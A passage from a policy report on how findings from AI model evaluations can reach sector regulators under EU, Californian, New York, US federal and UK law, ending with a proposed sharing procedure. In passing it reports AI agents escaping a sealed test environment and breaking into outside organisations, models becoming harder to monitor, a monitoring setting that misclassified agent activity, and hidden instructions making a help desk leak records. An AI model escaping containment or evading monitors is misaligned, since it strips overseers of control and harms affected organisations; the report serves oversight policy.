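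The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them. Britain's MHRA might qualify if it had such an arrangement. AISI's position is less clear because it tests models but is not a regulator.

If a testing body volunteers a finding to the European Commission and the Commission uses it in a case against a lab, the lab has a right to see the evidence. The full version normally goes only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may use it only for that case and related proceedings. Under the Commission's regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees to this access. AISI would have to check whether its testing agreements allow it to accept that condition.

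### Whether an evaluation can reach a medicines authority

Suppose the AI Office finds in an evaluation that a model doubles a child's dose. Suppose also that Ireland's medicines authority, which also supervises medical devices, is investigating dosing software that runs on the model. Under the AI Act, the authority that already supervises a product normally becomes its "market surveillance authority" for AI too, so the Irish authority can use Article 75(3).

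To do so, the Irish authority must send the AI Office a reasoned request explaining that it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the underlying model, and that it has made every appropriate effort to get that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the software complies. This wording seems broad enough to include an evaluation that the Office has already completed. The Irish authority must keep the evaluation confidential, but could use it to decide whether to demand a correction or take the software off the market.

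An evaluation could therefore lawfully reach the Irish authority, but the route has two serious weaknesses. First, the authority has to open an investigation and ask for the evaluation, although it may have no reason to suspect the model until it sees the evaluation. Second, the route depends on rules for high-risk systems, which the July amendments postponed until 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Until then, no high-risk requirements apply to the dosing software, so the AI Office could argue that there is no breach for it to help the Irish authority establish.

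The route would not help the same authority in its work on medicines. If a drug company used the model to analyse a clinical trial and the authority doubted the results, the authority would be reviewing a medicine, not supervising a high-risk AI system, so it would have to put its questions to the drug company.

A national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, if this is necessary and proportionate to the authority's work under the Act. The Irish authority could ask for a new evaluation with questions about children's doses, although the Commission could decline. A device maker can complain to the AI Office that the lab has broken the Act.

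### Whether it can reach a data protection authority

A data protection authority usually needs an extra step to obtain an evaluation. Suppose an employer uses software that ranks job applicants, and the AI Office finds that the model behind it can be tricked into revealing other people's applications. The market surveillance authority responsible for the software could obtain the evaluation under Article 75(3). The data protection authority could then request it from the market surveillance authority under Article 77, which gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to such information.

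Since the July amendments, Article 77 has covered information as well as documentation, and the market surveillance authority must hand over both without undue delay. The two authorities must also exchange information where they need it to enforce either the AI Act or other EU law on fundamental rights. This suggests the data protection authority could use the evaluation in a case about the applicants' personal data. If the material it receives is not enough to decide the case, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the software.

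Article 77 covers only the sensitive uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The high-risk rules for these uses begin on 2 December 2027. A bank's help desk is not one of these uses, so a data protection authority could not use Article 77 to learn that hidden instructions make the help desk leak customer records. The authority could still question the bank under data protection law once it had another reason to.

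When the company that built a model also sells the finished product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office generally supervises both the model and the product. Outside experts may help it monitor such products, and it must share the resulting information with the relevant national authorities. But Article 75a(8) limits the use of anything the Office collects under these powers to the purposes of the AI Act. A data protection authority that learned of a leak this way probably could not base a fine under data protection law on the information. The limit does not apply to the Office's evaluations of the model itself under Article 92, so a lab may have more protection for findings about its chatbot than for findings about the model that runs it.

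The Act does not expressly require the AI Office to share a model evaluation with anyone unasked. But the EU treaties oblige EU institutions and member states to cooperate sincerely, which gives the Office some basis for doing so, and Article 78 protects secrets rather than every fact about a model. The Office could probably send national authorities a short warning that names the model, describes the fault and includes a question that reveals it, without saying how the lab trained the model. Until the high-risk rules apply, such a warning seems the most practical way to inform a medicines or data protection authority.

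Each of these routes also needs an authority to receive the findings. In July the Commission warned that enforcement would depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities, according to its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### The role of financial supervisors

Article 74 makes national financial supervisors the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI that banks and insurers use directly in their financial services. That covers systems that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. If a lender's scoring software runs on a general-purpose model, the lender's supervisor can therefore use the 30-day route without going through another authority.

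National bank supervisors in the eurozone's common supervision system must report to the European Central Bank, without delay, anything they learn in this role that could be relevant to its own supervision of banks. This is one of the few provisions in the Act that require information to be shared without a request. But the duty covers only what the national supervisor discovers, and a finding about a model's ability to break into banks would originate elsewhere. Article 74 gives the supervisor no right to obtain that finding, because it concerns an attacker's use of AI, not the bank's.

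### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to several providers, and those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

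By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic was whether labs run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the Commission.

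In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Opening an investigation would not mean OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law, and the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models without opening one. Formal proceedings are the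 step that can lead to a fine, and the company would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

The answers could be useful to sector regulators. If an agent copied personal records from a European organisation, the local data protection authority would want to know which records and when. But the 30-day route would not help the authority, since nobody would be investigating a high-risk system. The authority would depend on the victim, the lab or a voluntary warning from the AI Office for that information.

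### The argument that research is exempt

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that the investigations raise the question of whether the Act covers rogue models in a lab's tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market. Lawyers have argued that the Act therefore doesn't cover either summer incident, because both happened during tests.

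The wording supports them, especially in OpenAI's case, where most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model. Article 2(8) does not protect testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a sealed environment, so their accidental escape does not fit the definition well.

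The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires labs to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also say that it is examining how a company protects the models it already sells, and that an escape during testing is evidence about those protections.

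The exemption in Article 2(8) seems to protect a company better from a fine for the escape than from having to answer questions about it. The Commission may request any information it needs to check whether a company complies, and it can hardly decide whether the exemption applies without knowing what happened. As worded, the exemption would also not cover a test of a model already on sale in the EU, because it ends when the model reaches the market.

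If a court ruled for the labs, the AI Office could still evaluate models after release, but it would have a weaker claim to test results from before release, and regulators would again depend on voluntary agreements for early warnings. Article 2(8) would still require pre-release research to follow other applicable EU law, so a data protection authority could investigate stolen records under its own powers.

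### What California collects

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of the results of those assessments and of the part outside evaluators played. A finding by CAISI could therefore appear in that summary, but in the developer's words and after any redactions for trade secrets or security.

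Every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the law's only regular requirement to give the state test findings that the public cannot see. It helps the state learn about risks from models that a lab uses internally for months before release, or never releases. But unlike the Commission, the office has no power under this law to demand the transcripts behind the summary or to test the model.

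A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must arise from certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A chatbot that gives one child the wrong dose falls far below this threshold, as does a help desk that leaks customer records. Bank supervisors might learn something from an assessment of a model's hacking ability, but the other sector regulators would find little of use in assessments of catastrophic risk.

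Labs must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if somebody is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow this definition is. The break-in seems to have injured nobody and did not cause $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it under this definition only if the agents' conduct counted as deception that increased catastrophic risk. That is debatable, because the agents evaded a barrier by finding an unintended way to communicate with one another, which does not necessarily mean they deceived the people who built it.

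California exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law. Its sharing clause lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general pass incident reports, and reports from whistleblowers at labs, to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. In doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The internal-use summaries are the most likely to contain test findings, but they are the hardest to pass on because the clause does not mention them and the law separately restricts access to staff with a specific need to know.

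### What New York will collect

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's definitions, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue, so it has the same gaps in covering clinical advice and leaks of personal data. Labs will have to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS).

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A lab must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new office may also write rules requiring further reporting, including more information after an incident. It could use this power to ask for test conditions and model versions.

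New York's sharing clause is also broader. The office may send both incident reports and risk summaries to other governmental entities, including the state's attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026). The statute lists factors for the office to consider first. Neither law firm mentions a limit on how recipients may use the reports, and the attorney general enforces the act, so a lab's reports could be used against it.

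Neither firm describes a specific exemption from New York's public-records law either. Wiley notes that the office must set up a confidential way to submit the summaries and take reasonable precautions against unauthorised access. The law's general exceptions also protect trade secrets and information whose release would endanger people or computer security. These would cover a working attack, but the state might have to argue that they cover an ordinary test score. Labs would have more certainty if the office settled this in its rules before the first reports arrive.

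The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) already supervises New York's banks, so it will hold both the labs' reports and the banks' examination records. If a lab reported that an internal model could cause a billion-dollar cyberattack, DFS's bank examiners would have an obvious use for the warning, but they might not see it because the office holding the reports must limit access to authorised staff. DFS could solve this by authorising a few senior bank examiners to read the reports.

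Federal action could change these state duties. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing challenges to state AI laws that his administration considers too onerous. The administration also wants comprehensive federal legislation to replace differing state laws, according to Wiley. But the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, none yet law, would not override stronger state laws. New York's law also lets labs meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if DFS approves one, though they would still have to send DFS copies of their reports. No such standard existed in May 2026, according to Davis Polk.

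### Sharing New York's reports with other states

Most states have no law under which they would receive these reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed in September that New York send the reports to other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is concerned that labs often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so the first sign of a danger may be in a confidential report.

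New York probably has the power to send the reports to an agency of another state. The RAISE Act allows sharing with other governmental entities, and the ordinary meaning of those words includes such an agency. The Act's only named example is New York's attorney general, so a lab could argue that the legislature meant only New York bodies. That reading seems weaker, but DFS could remove the doubt by stating its interpretation in a rule.

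The recipient may not be able to keep a forwarded report confidential. California's public-records exemption covers reports that developers submit under California's law. It may not cover a report that a lab submitted in New York and DFS forwarded to California. If it doesn't, California would have to rely on a more general exemption, as a state with no AI reporting law always would. A journalist could then request the report from whichever state had the weakest protection.

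A financial platform might help with this, depending on which one New York used. For example, states license mortgage lenders and other financial companies through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System. A federal statute, 12 USC 5111, preserves the confidentiality of material that regulators share through that system and protects it from public-records requests and from discovery in private lawsuits.

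But the statute provides for sharing with officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. That includes California's banking regulator but not its Office of Emergency Services or most health departments. Congress also created the protection for a licensing system, so a court might doubt that it covers a report about an AI model helping to make a biological weapon. A lab that relied on the protection would be taking a risk until a court or Congress confirmed that it applies.

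The proposal therefore works best for telling other states' bank supervisors about risks to banks, since those supervisors already use such platforms and have rules for handling each other's secrets. For other recipients, DFS should first get a written commitment naming the law the recipient would use to refuse a public-records request. If there is no such law, DFS could send a short warning that leaves out the lab's secrets. New York can start without new legislation, but giving every state the same protection would require a federal statute or an exemption in each state's law.

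## Proposed powers in the United States and the United Kingdom

No law in the United States or Britain requires a lab to let the government test a general-purpose model before release. Three bills in Congress would make outside evaluation of advanced models compulsory, and the British government promised legislation in 2024. Compulsory testing should produce more findings, but they will reach a sector regulator only if the law also deals with who may receive them, and the American proposals contain little on that.

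### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills that would each create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
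| Who would evaluate | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the labs |
| Control over release | Government may block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Government must approve each advanced model first | Models must meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary may block release |
| Status, 5 December 2026 | Not law; an earlier version went to House committees in July | Not law; Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft |

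The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills when Democrats take control of Congress that month, but the record so far is discouraging. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). President Trump, who could veto a bill, still opposed regulation in September (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

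The administration may be moving towards outside evaluation anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given labs until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Private auditors could therefore hold new findings within weeks, and no statute would govern who else sees them.

### Where the findings would go

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, has the most detailed published provisions on sharing. It defines a "very large" developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether such a developer manages catastrophic risks adequately, and would report to the department. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write rules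 for submitting reports securely and protecting trade secrets.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and referrals. They enforce consumer protection law in most states and privacy law in many, so this is the closest any part of the three bills is known to come to reaching a sector regulator. If a verifier reported that a lab ignored warnings about its model's hacking ability, an attorney general could ask whether the lab had misled customers about security.

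But an attorney general would probably not learn from these reports that a model recommends twice the correct dose of painkiller for a child. The July text defines an assessment as a review of the lab's safety framework, governance, monitoring and repairs, so the report might include little about individual answers. The text also keeps California's and New York's high threshold for catastrophic risk.

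Its definition of a reportable incident is wider than the states' definitions. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. An earlier draft had also dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The bill might help federal regulators indirectly. The Paperwork Reduction Act's provision on sharing information between agencies has a ten-company threshold, and CAISI has too few voluntary agreements to meet it. Federal rules treat a reporting duty in a regulation of general application as meeting the threshold, however few companies it affects. If Commerce collected reports under such a regulation, it could share them with the FDA or the OCC unless another law forbade it. A lab would argue that the Trade Secrets Act does forbid it. Congress could settle the argument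 by adding a sentence to the bill that names the eligible agencies and authorises the disclosure.

The July text would also take time to produce anything. If it became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until late August to write the main rules, and the first independent audits of labs' compliance with their own safety frameworks would be due by March 2028.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government its own findings by having its evaluators test models both before a lab used them internally and before release. The evaluators could therefore see a fault months before any customer did. Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions passing results to medicines, bank, consumer or data regulators. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking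 comments, so a regulator that wants a clause on sharing results has a good opportunity to ask for one.

Two other features of the draft would make that clause harder to write. The evaluators would work for a government that could block the model, so engineers would have less reason to speak freely to them than pilots have with NASA. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and the victims' lawyers would want the evaluators' reports. Congress would need to decide whether plaintiffs could obtain those reports, and whether sharing a report with the FDA would remove any protection it had. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

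Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must for a new drug. Hashim and colleagues' summary of the bill does not describe any sharing with sector regulators. The bill would use private evaluators, whereas the FDA has its own reviewers. Laws on sharing between federal agencies do not apply to a private company's files, so if an evaluator sent Commerce only its conclusion, the FDA could not get the transcripts from another agency. The bill or its rules would have to require evaluators to keep the evidence and produce it on request.

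An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would instead have the Energy Department run compulsory tests. Proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for oversight. That evidence could lead to better laws, but it would not alert an OCC examiner to a fault in a bank's chatbot.

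### The June bill and state reports

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Trahan released as a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. The draft would have put CAISI into law and given it $300 million, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Labs would have reported accidents to CAISI, CAISI-licensed auditors would have checked the labs, and each violation would have carried a civil penalty of $1 million (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

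The draft would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, including those of California and New York, but not state laws on privacy and consumer protection (Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). New York's Department of Financial Services could have lost the reports it is due to start receiving in January. To partly offset such losses, state attorneys general could have opted in to receive all the non-public information from the federal scheme and could have helped to enforce it. Trahan's office argued that this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026)). But New York's attorney general does not examine banks, so the state's bank examiners would have had to ask her for information that their own department had previously held.

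The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the draft's override of state law in July, and Trahan's latest version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined that version.

Obernolte's plan for CAISI also continued as a separate bill, which the House Science Committee approved on 25 June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Putting CAISI into law would protect it from abolition by a future Commerce Secretary, but would not by itself let it send findings to any new recipients.

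### Britain's promised law

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July, the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, that it would seek to legislate. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make the labs' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, separate from his department.

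In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. In June the paper reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September, and the government had published no frontier AI bill by the end of the year. The institute still relied on voluntary access in September 2026.

Kyle's plan would have given the institute more independence, but its effect on regulators would have depended on the powers Parliament included. A government department can do many things without specific permission from Parliament, including sharing information where no law or duty of confidence prevents it. A body created by statute generally has only the powers that the statute gives it. If Parliament made the institute independent without an information gateway, the institute might find it harder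 to tell the MHRA about a dosing error than it does now.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was worried by reports that the testing institute had not received access to some models, and asked the government to name any developer that refused. It also said the £10 million that ministers had announced for regulators' AI skills was clearly insufficient. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, argued the same year that the testing institute should be part of a wider system with the sector regulators, backed by legal powers to obtain access to models.

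In March 2025, Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced a private member's bill in the House of Lords that would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in their responsibilities. The government does not back the bill. The authority would be suited to faults that fall between two regulators' responsibilities, such as bad medical advice from a general chatbot, but it would still need findings to give them.

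Ministers could also build on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom work together. The forum could receive a warning about a widely used model and decide which member should follow it up. The MHRA is not a member, so it would need a separate arrangement.

### Four ways to write a sharing power

Legislators in either country can choose among four designs or combine them. The designs' effect on access depends on whether a lab may still refuse a test.

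| Legal design | If testing stays voluntary | If testing becomes compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: the testing body may share | Little effect, because a lab can ask for a promise not to share | Access is secure; officials may still choose not to share |
| Duty: the testing body must share findings above a threshold | Labs may withhold the model versions most likely to cross the threshold | Access is secure; labs will dispute whether a finding crosses it |
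| Request: a regulator may demand findings | Labs may limit what testers record or take away | Access is secure if the law also requires records |
| Commission: a regulator may order a new test | Greatest risk of refusal, including for security tests | Access is secure; the regulator's tests compete with others for staff and time |

A law that permits regulators to share findings is the easiest kind to pass because it forces nobody to do anything. New York's sharing clause and the Bank of England's gateways both permit sharing without requiring it. But officials may choose not to share, as when Washington Mutual's supervisor resisted giving the FDIC more access.

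A duty to report removes that choice, and Anthropic included one in a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress. Independent evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft's threshold resembles California's, so the duty would not cover most of what the FDA or a data protection authority needs. For the FDA, Congress could set a lower threshold that requires a report when testers have reproduced a fault on a version available to customers and the fault could seriously injure one person. Both conditions are fairly easy to check.

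When testing is voluntary, a duty to share findings with regulators might alarm labs less than a broad permission to share them, if the duty has a clear threshold, because labs could predict which findings would be shared. A vague threshold would be worse for everyone. Testers might also call a fault preliminary to avoid a dispute, so the duty should cover credible warnings and let the testing body correct them later.

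A right to request, such as the EU's 30-day route, gives the regulator more control. The main difficulty is that a regulator must suspect something before it asks. A short list of completed tests, showing the model, date and subject but no results, would help. The OCC could see that CAISI had tested the model used in a bank's help desk for leaks of customer data, and could then request that report. Some labs would object even to the list because it could reveal an unreleased product, so entries for unreleased models might have to wait until launch.

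The power to commission a test is the strongest of the four, and British financial regulators already have a version of it. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a firm they supervise to pay for a report by an outside expert. The FCA could therefore order a bank to pay for a test of its help desk without new legislation, and the test would need only ordinary customer access from the lab. The FCA could not use this power to get access to the model with its safeguards off, because the power covers financial firms and not the lab.

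Extending such a power to labs while testing remained voluntary would probably be a mistake, because labs would expect to lose more from enforcement. If access were compulsory, the objection would be mainly practical, because testing time is short and somebody would have to decide whether the MHRA's questions or the security tests went first.

A duty on testing bodies to send short warnings would work well alongside a right for regulators to request the details. Regulators would learn from the warning what to ask for, and the testing body could keep sensitive material until a regulator had a reason to see it.

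### The case for compulsory testing

Supporters mostly argue that a lab should not decide whether anyone checks its work. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself". Schiff wants Congress to require independent monitors at every company, including those that would never volunteer (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). In October, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

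The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Senate leaders a similar appeal with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. Britain's experience supports this, since AISI lost early access to new models within weeks because of an American request. A British law might not have prevented that entirely, because an American lab could have delayed its British release, but it would have given labs a stronger reason not to refuse access.

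For sector regulators, the best reason to compel labs to allow testing is that access would no longer depend on a lab's consent. The law already works this way for banks and drug companies. A testing body could share a finding because the law allowed it, without worrying that the lab would cancel the next test. This matters most for findings that embarrass a lab, which it would be least willing to share.

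### The case against

Cost is the most familiar objection, and industry critics of the June draft attacked its audit and data-sharing requirements. The objection seems weak for labs that spend at least $10 billion on AI in three years, since they could easily pay a few specialists' salaries. It would be stronger if Congress set the thresholds low enough to cover a university or a small company that adapts an existing model. The July bill would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, which helps keep smaller developers out but may also exempt some dangerous models.

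Regulatory capacity is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each frontier model, but the lab may release the model if CAISI misses the deadline. It concludes that this requirement binds labs only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. A shortage would probably hurt sector regulators first, because overworked testers would drop questions about children's doses before questions about biological weapons. The $300 million in the June draft would have helped, but the FDA and other regulators receiving the results would also need people who could interpret them.

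The institute also warned that an AI law could be in force for years before a regulator received anything under it if its reporting threshold were as vague as the one in the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Compulsory testing would also concentrate sensitive data. Charnock and colleagues listed leaks among the main obstacles to deeper voluntary testing, and the danger would be greater if one office held every lab's secrets and a collection of working attacks. Using private evaluators would spread the material across several organisations, so one theft would expose less, but attackers would have more targets. Labs might also choose which evaluator to hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent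 body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the companies they test.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes concerns about CAISI's independence from the White House. A government that could demand every model and block any release might favour one lab over another for political reasons. Rules on who may see a finding, with a record of each disclosure, would protect labs against such favouritism as well as leaks.

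The White House has been most concerned about slowing releases. Earlier drafts of Trump's June order would have given the government 90 days of early access to a model instead of 30, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Delay can do harm, since the same model that helps an attacker may help a hospital find its security flaws first. Anthropic's draft bill provides for periodic outside evaluation but would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

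Most of these objections concern compulsory testing and are much weaker against compulsory sharing. A law requiring CAISI to warn the FDA about a serious fault it had already found would cost little and delay no release. It would slightly increase the risk of a leak, and some labs might refuse a test because of it. But Congress could pass such a law, and Parliament a similar one, without resolving the argument over licensing.

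## Writing and running a sharing procedure

Whatever the law permits or requires, a testing body's staff need to know whom to tell about a finding, how soon and in what form. The body can settle most of this in a written procedure before a test begins. The time limits suggested below are short enough to fit within a 30-day test.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agree recipients and purposes | Testing body, lab and regulators | Before the lab hands over the model |
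| Grade the finding | Two testers, separately | One working day after confirming the result |
| Correct factual errors | Lab | Three working days |
| Choose the form of disclosure | Testing body | The day the correction period ends |
| Transfer the finding | Testing body | The next working day; the regulator acknowledges it within one more |
| Record how the regulator used it | Regulator | After 20 working days, then every three months until the matter closes |
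| Update or withdraw it | Testing body | Two working days after a new result |

### Settling access and recipients first

Before anyone knows the results, the lab and the testing body should agree on which regulators will receive them. At that stage the lab has little reason to object to any particular regulator, because it cannot tell which one will take an interest in its model, as it could after a bad result.

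Each regulator should name a contact and a deputy, and tell the testing body which decisions it has coming up. A practice message will show whether someone reads the mailbox and has the security clearance to open what arrives.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent advice on the terms of access. An embedded assessment places independent evaluators inside a lab, usually in its offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as the lab's own risk specialists. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR thought an outsider would have struggled to discover that changing a single setting caused the monitoring to misclassify an agent's activity. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent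 six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not question the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a lab grant evaluators' requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason. In return, evaluators would use the lab's laptops, let the lab log what they do, and take little or no material away. A testing agreement could include the rule on refusals even if the evaluators work from their own offices.

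The agreement should also cover what evaluators learn by accident. An evaluator studying agent monitoring might overhear that the lab's chatbot has been telling parents the wrong doses. The paper would let evaluators leave out matters clearly outside their assessment's scope, provided this does not hide a serious safety concern. The overheard remark would be a good reason to run a dosing test, though poor evidence to send to the MHRA.

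### Grading and correcting a finding

Testers should grade severity and confidence separately. If they multiplied the two, a doubtful sign of a catastrophe could get the same score as a well-confirmed minor problem, even though the first needs a same-day warning and the second can wait until the lab has checked it for errors.

| Possible harm | Weak evidence: few cases, or nobody has repeated the result | Fair evidence: a second tester repeated it | Strong evidence: repeated on the version customers will get |
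|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Hold and retest | Quarterly report | Summary after the correction period |
| Serious injury to one person, loss of many people's data, or a costly attack on a firm | Hold and retest within five working days | Summary after the correction period | Warning the same day |
| Many deaths, or the loss of an essential service | Warning the same day, marked as unconfirmed | Warning the same day | Warning the same day |

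Charnock and colleagues would send concerns first to a senior safety employee at the lab, then to its board or another oversight body, and to a government body only in exceptional cases, but they leave open what should trigger a report to government. That order makes sense for a weakness in the lab's own monitoring, which the lab is best placed to fix. It is too slow for a dosing error in a product about to go on sale, so the regulator and the lab should learn of such an error at the same time.

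During the correction period, the lab may point out factual errors and ask the testing body to remove secrets, but it may not strike out a result for being embarrassing. The testing body decides whether to make the requested changes and records any disagreement next to the finding. If the lab doesn't reply in time, the testing body sends the finding unchanged.

The investigation at OpenAI shows why labs should see drafts and how such review can give them too much control. The evaluators had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so they could address limitations in earlier versions of their report. However, the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work, which comes close to a veto. By contrast, METR had published a report on four labs that spring without needing the labs' approval.

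Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the lab block publication of the findings, but not of the fact that an assessment took place. Such a clause may persuade a nervous lab to take part. It should apply only to publication, so that the testing body can still share the findings with regulators in confidence.

### Choosing a form of disclosure

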